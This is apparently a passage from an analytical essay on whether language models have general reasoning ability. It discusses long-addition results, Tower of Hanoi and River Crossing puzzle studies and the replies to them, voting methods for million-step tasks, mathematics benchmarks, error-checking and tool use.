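|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
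| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If every step carried the same independent risk of error, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 additions. That is good evidence that it can repeat a procedure, but weaker evidence that it has a rule for adding numbers of any length, because the values were small and a model can add them in any order or in groups.

The argument works fairly well for small models with narrow training, but not for large commercial ones. Song and colleagues call a failure fundamental when it comes from the design of LLMs and appears across many tasks. Addition errors don't seem fundamental in this sense, since networks of the same design can implement an exact procedure. Large models may still have the addition rule only in written form and use rougher methods within a single forward pass. Most people also need paper for a 50-digit sum. Whether such a model "has the rule" depends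 on whether its written working counts.

### Puzzles of growing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, made a broader case with puzzles. The paper, by six researchers at Apple, became the best-known sceptical study of reasoning models. Its argument is roughly this:

1. A system with a general ability to solve problems would solve larger versions of a puzzle, as long as it had room to write out the solution.
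2. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of reasoning models falls almost to zero, although they have plenty of room left.
3. Therefore these models lack "generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 8 disks need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

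The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point, they also wrote less reasoning as the puzzle got harder. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference on this puzzle or the checkers puzzle.

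The position of the first mistake is harder to explain as noise. Claude got more than 100 moves into the 10-disk puzzle but fewer than 50 into the 12-disk one. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the 10-disk solution, so a method with a constant error rate should have got about equally far in both. Claude also solved the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

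### Replies and reruns

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests for the models' failures. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection was clearly correct, because River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. In a revised version of their paper, they dropped these cases and replied that the models had already begun to fail with three pairs.

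Another objection was that long solutions don't fit within the output limit. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the 8-disk solution needs only about 2,600. Lawsen therefore argued that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with 8 disks came at around move 40. Stopping early to save space could explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move near the start, so their argument is stronger on this point.

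*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. It still failed at around 8 disks, which is further evidence that the output limit doesn't fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks and often moved back and forth without making progress.

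River Crossing gave very different results. Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take about 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, which the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is long but repetitive, since two pairs can cross and one can return until everyone is over. With a boat for three, far fewer sequences work. In River Crossing, at least, the difficulty came more from finding a solution than from writing out a long one.

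In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call to the model received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the new position. Software then passed the new position to the next call.

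To correct mistakes, the software asked for each move several times and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were wrong more often. If the model gets each move right with probability $p$, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, a lead of $k$ votes gives the whole solution of $s$ moves a chance of success of

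$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

For 20 disks, the formula gives these chances:

| Lead required | 1% error rate per move | 0.1% error rate per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | over 99.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini was wrong about once in 1,000 moves on its shorter answers, so a lead of three votes was enough. The formula also assumes that repeated attempts fail independently, which was only partly true, and one awkward move took 18 rounds of voting.

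In tests without voting, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. When each call contained only one position, the models could apply the strategy to large puzzles as well as to small ones. A single long answer also contains hundreds of old positions. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and Sun, which found that earlier information disrupts the retrieval of newer updates much more in LLMs than in people. This interference would make it harder to track where each disk is.

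Sinha and colleagues argue that "execution failures in long tasks should not be misinterpreted as the inability to ...". That seems right for the Tower of Hanoi, where models could apply a stated method but could not keep it up through a long answer. It doesn't explain the failures on short River Crossing puzzles, which look more like a weakness in planning.

Newer models may plan better. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at rearranging blocks and that its reasoning grew in proportion to the plan's length, whereas the 2025 models had cut their reasoning short. According to summaries of its reasoning, the model listed which blocks it had to remove from each block it needed, then worked through them in order. Such summaries are weak evidence of what happened inside the network. No one seems to have repeated all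 four of Apple's puzzles on the leading models of late 2026.

### Advanced mathematics without reliable arithmetic

Bie and colleagues find the contrast between olympiad medals and failed long sums surprising but not contradictory, and they don't infer from it that the models' mathematics involves no reasoning. Many people find the contrast damning, and a sceptic may conclude that the mathematics comes from something shallower than reasoning, such as memory of similar problems. Firestone describes this inference as a common reaction to strange machine failures, which seem to show that humanlike successes elsewhere had "unhumanlike origins".

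The mathematical half of the contrast became much stronger in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the FrontierMath benchmark, whose Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. The best Tier 4 score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch had corrected the problem set between the two scores, so they aren't strictly comparable, but corrections can't account for a rise of that size. It is now much less plausible that models succeed by remembering similar problems, although a score alone can't show how closely the problems resembled the training text.

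The evidence doesn't show that any one system is both brilliant at olympiad problems and weak at addition, at least not to the degree that the contrast suggests. The olympiad medals went to a special version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model, while Bie and colleagues tested the ordinary Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 on addition. GPT-6 Astra came out a year after GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published its results on 100-digit sums.

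Even if one does, the sceptic still has to assume that anything capable of advanced mathematics must first have mastered arithmetic. This is true of people because schools teach arithmetic first and people do much of their early mathematics by hand. An LLM learns from all of its training text together. Developers also reward it for correct answers to hard problems, and have little reason to train it on 100-digit sums that a calculator can do.

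The two tasks also make different demands. A long sum requires many trivial steps, and a wrong digit looks as plausible as a right one. A hard problem may depend on a few good ideas, and a false step in a proof often leads to a contradiction that prompts the solver to go back. Lawsen similarly argues that the Tower of Hanoi takes a huge number of moves but hardly any thought about each one, while rearranging blocks takes few moves, though the shortest solution can be very hard to find.

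The contrast therefore shows that machines don't acquire skills in the order humans do. It doesn't show that they lack general reasoning, but it does weaken the common argument that a system good enough for research mathematics must be reliable at simple things. Someone buying access to a model has to test its addition, which an employer hiring a mathematician wouldn't need to do. Bie and colleagues' best sceptical point is their warning of "considerable weaknesses that we cannot fully anticipate". They doubt that fixing such weaknesses one at a time will ever produce a reliable general-purpose system.

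### Solving a problem and checking the solution

Another argument is that reasoning requires noticing when a step has gone wrong, so LLMs, which often carry on after a mistake, are not really reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues come closest to this view. On the hardest puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on an early wrong solution and used its remaining tokens on it. They take this as a sign that reasoning models have only a limited ability to correct themselves.

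*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 7 disks without extended reasoning. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves until move 63, then wrote that all the disks had reached the last peg. The puzzle requires at least 63 moves with 6 disks and 127 with 7.

Larger reasoning models do better than this. On puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude usually explored wrong solutions before reaching a right one, so it recovered from many of its mistakes. On the easiest puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones.

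Solving a problem and monitoring the solution are separate abilities. A pocket calculator adds correctly but has no way to detect an error, and a referee can find the gap in a proof that they could never have written. The two abilities are also separate in LLMs. The small model that Park and colleagues trained judged its own knowledge slightly better than GPT-5.2 did, though it knew far less.

A system can become more reliable without detecting any mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected by wrong totals earlier in the conversation, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning never referred to the earlier answers, so the models probably ignored the mistakes rather than spotting them. Removing the conversation history also helped models without reasoning, while telling them to check their answers solved only part of the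 problem. In the million-move solution, the model likewise didn't need to recognise an error in any one call, because the votes from other calls outweighed it.

Noticing mistakes matters most when nothing outside the model will catch them. An agent that works alone for hours will almost certainly make some, and the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested often became more confident during tasks they went on to fail. This is a serious weakness in an agent that works alone, but we can infer little from it about whether the model can apply a method to a new case.

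Much of the disagreement comes from using "general reasoning" for different abilities. The same model can have one of them and lack another:

| Ability | Evidence against | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a known method at any size | Small fine-tuned models fail just beyond their training lengths | The error rate per move stays steady as disks are added |
| Carrying out a long method without help | Reasoning models of 2025 fail at about 8 disks | GPT-5 adds 2,176 values in one turn |
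| Finding a solution to an unfamiliar problem | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails River Crossing with three pairs | GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Noticing one's own mistakes | Agents grow more confident as they fail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovers from wrong attempts at medium-sized puzzles |

The evidence against models' ability to find new solutions is the most outdated, because it comes from early 2025 and later models have done much better on similar problems. The evidence on whether models notice mistakes has changed less. Tests of agents from October 2026 still found severe overconfidence.

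### Is a model with a calculator one system?

The results of all these tests depend on what the model is allowed to use. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Nearly every program was correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. In Lawsen's view, the models already understood the puzzle, and the original test failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing".

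Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method, so using software would defeat the purpose. They also refer to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. They doubt that a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex programs or coordinate several tools.

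The last of these claims has not held up well, since models that fail at long sums can write useful software. But Shojaee and colleagues are right that a program for the Tower of Hanoi proves little, because it is a textbook exercise that the models have probably seen many times. The researchers accept that tests with tools are more informative when no one has published a program for the problem and the model has to work one out. A puzzle with newly invented rules would therefore make a better test than Lawsen's.

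The boundary of the model itself is also hard to draw. A chain of thought already lies outside the network, yet Shojaee and colleagues allow a chain of thought but not code. Their distinction is still reasonable, because the model carries out the written steps itself, whereas code or a calculator carries them out for it. If someone asks for the sum of two numbers, a calculator does all the adding, and a right answer shows only that the model used the calculator when it should. If someone asks how much a pension will be worth, the model has to choose the formula and the assumptions before the calculator can do the arithmetic, so a right answer is good evidence about the model.

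The same test applies to the million-move solution. Meyerson and colleagues didn't allow their models any tools, but the prompt supplied the strategy, and ordinary software tracked the position and counted the votes. The experiment shows that a small model can apply a stated rule to almost any position, but not that it could have found the rule or kept its place for a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish having an insight from executing it, and they leave aside whether LLMs really reason.

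Models and people should be compared with equivalent tools, so a person with pencil and paper should be matched with a model that writes out its steps, and a person with a computer with a model that can run code. For users who just need the answer, the whole system matters, including the calculator and whether the model uses it. Most of them don't need a model to add without specialised tools, which Bie and colleagues say would require new designs and training methods. But much reasoning, as Sinha and colleagues point out, is too fuzzy to turn into a program, so users still need the model to do some of it reliably on its own.
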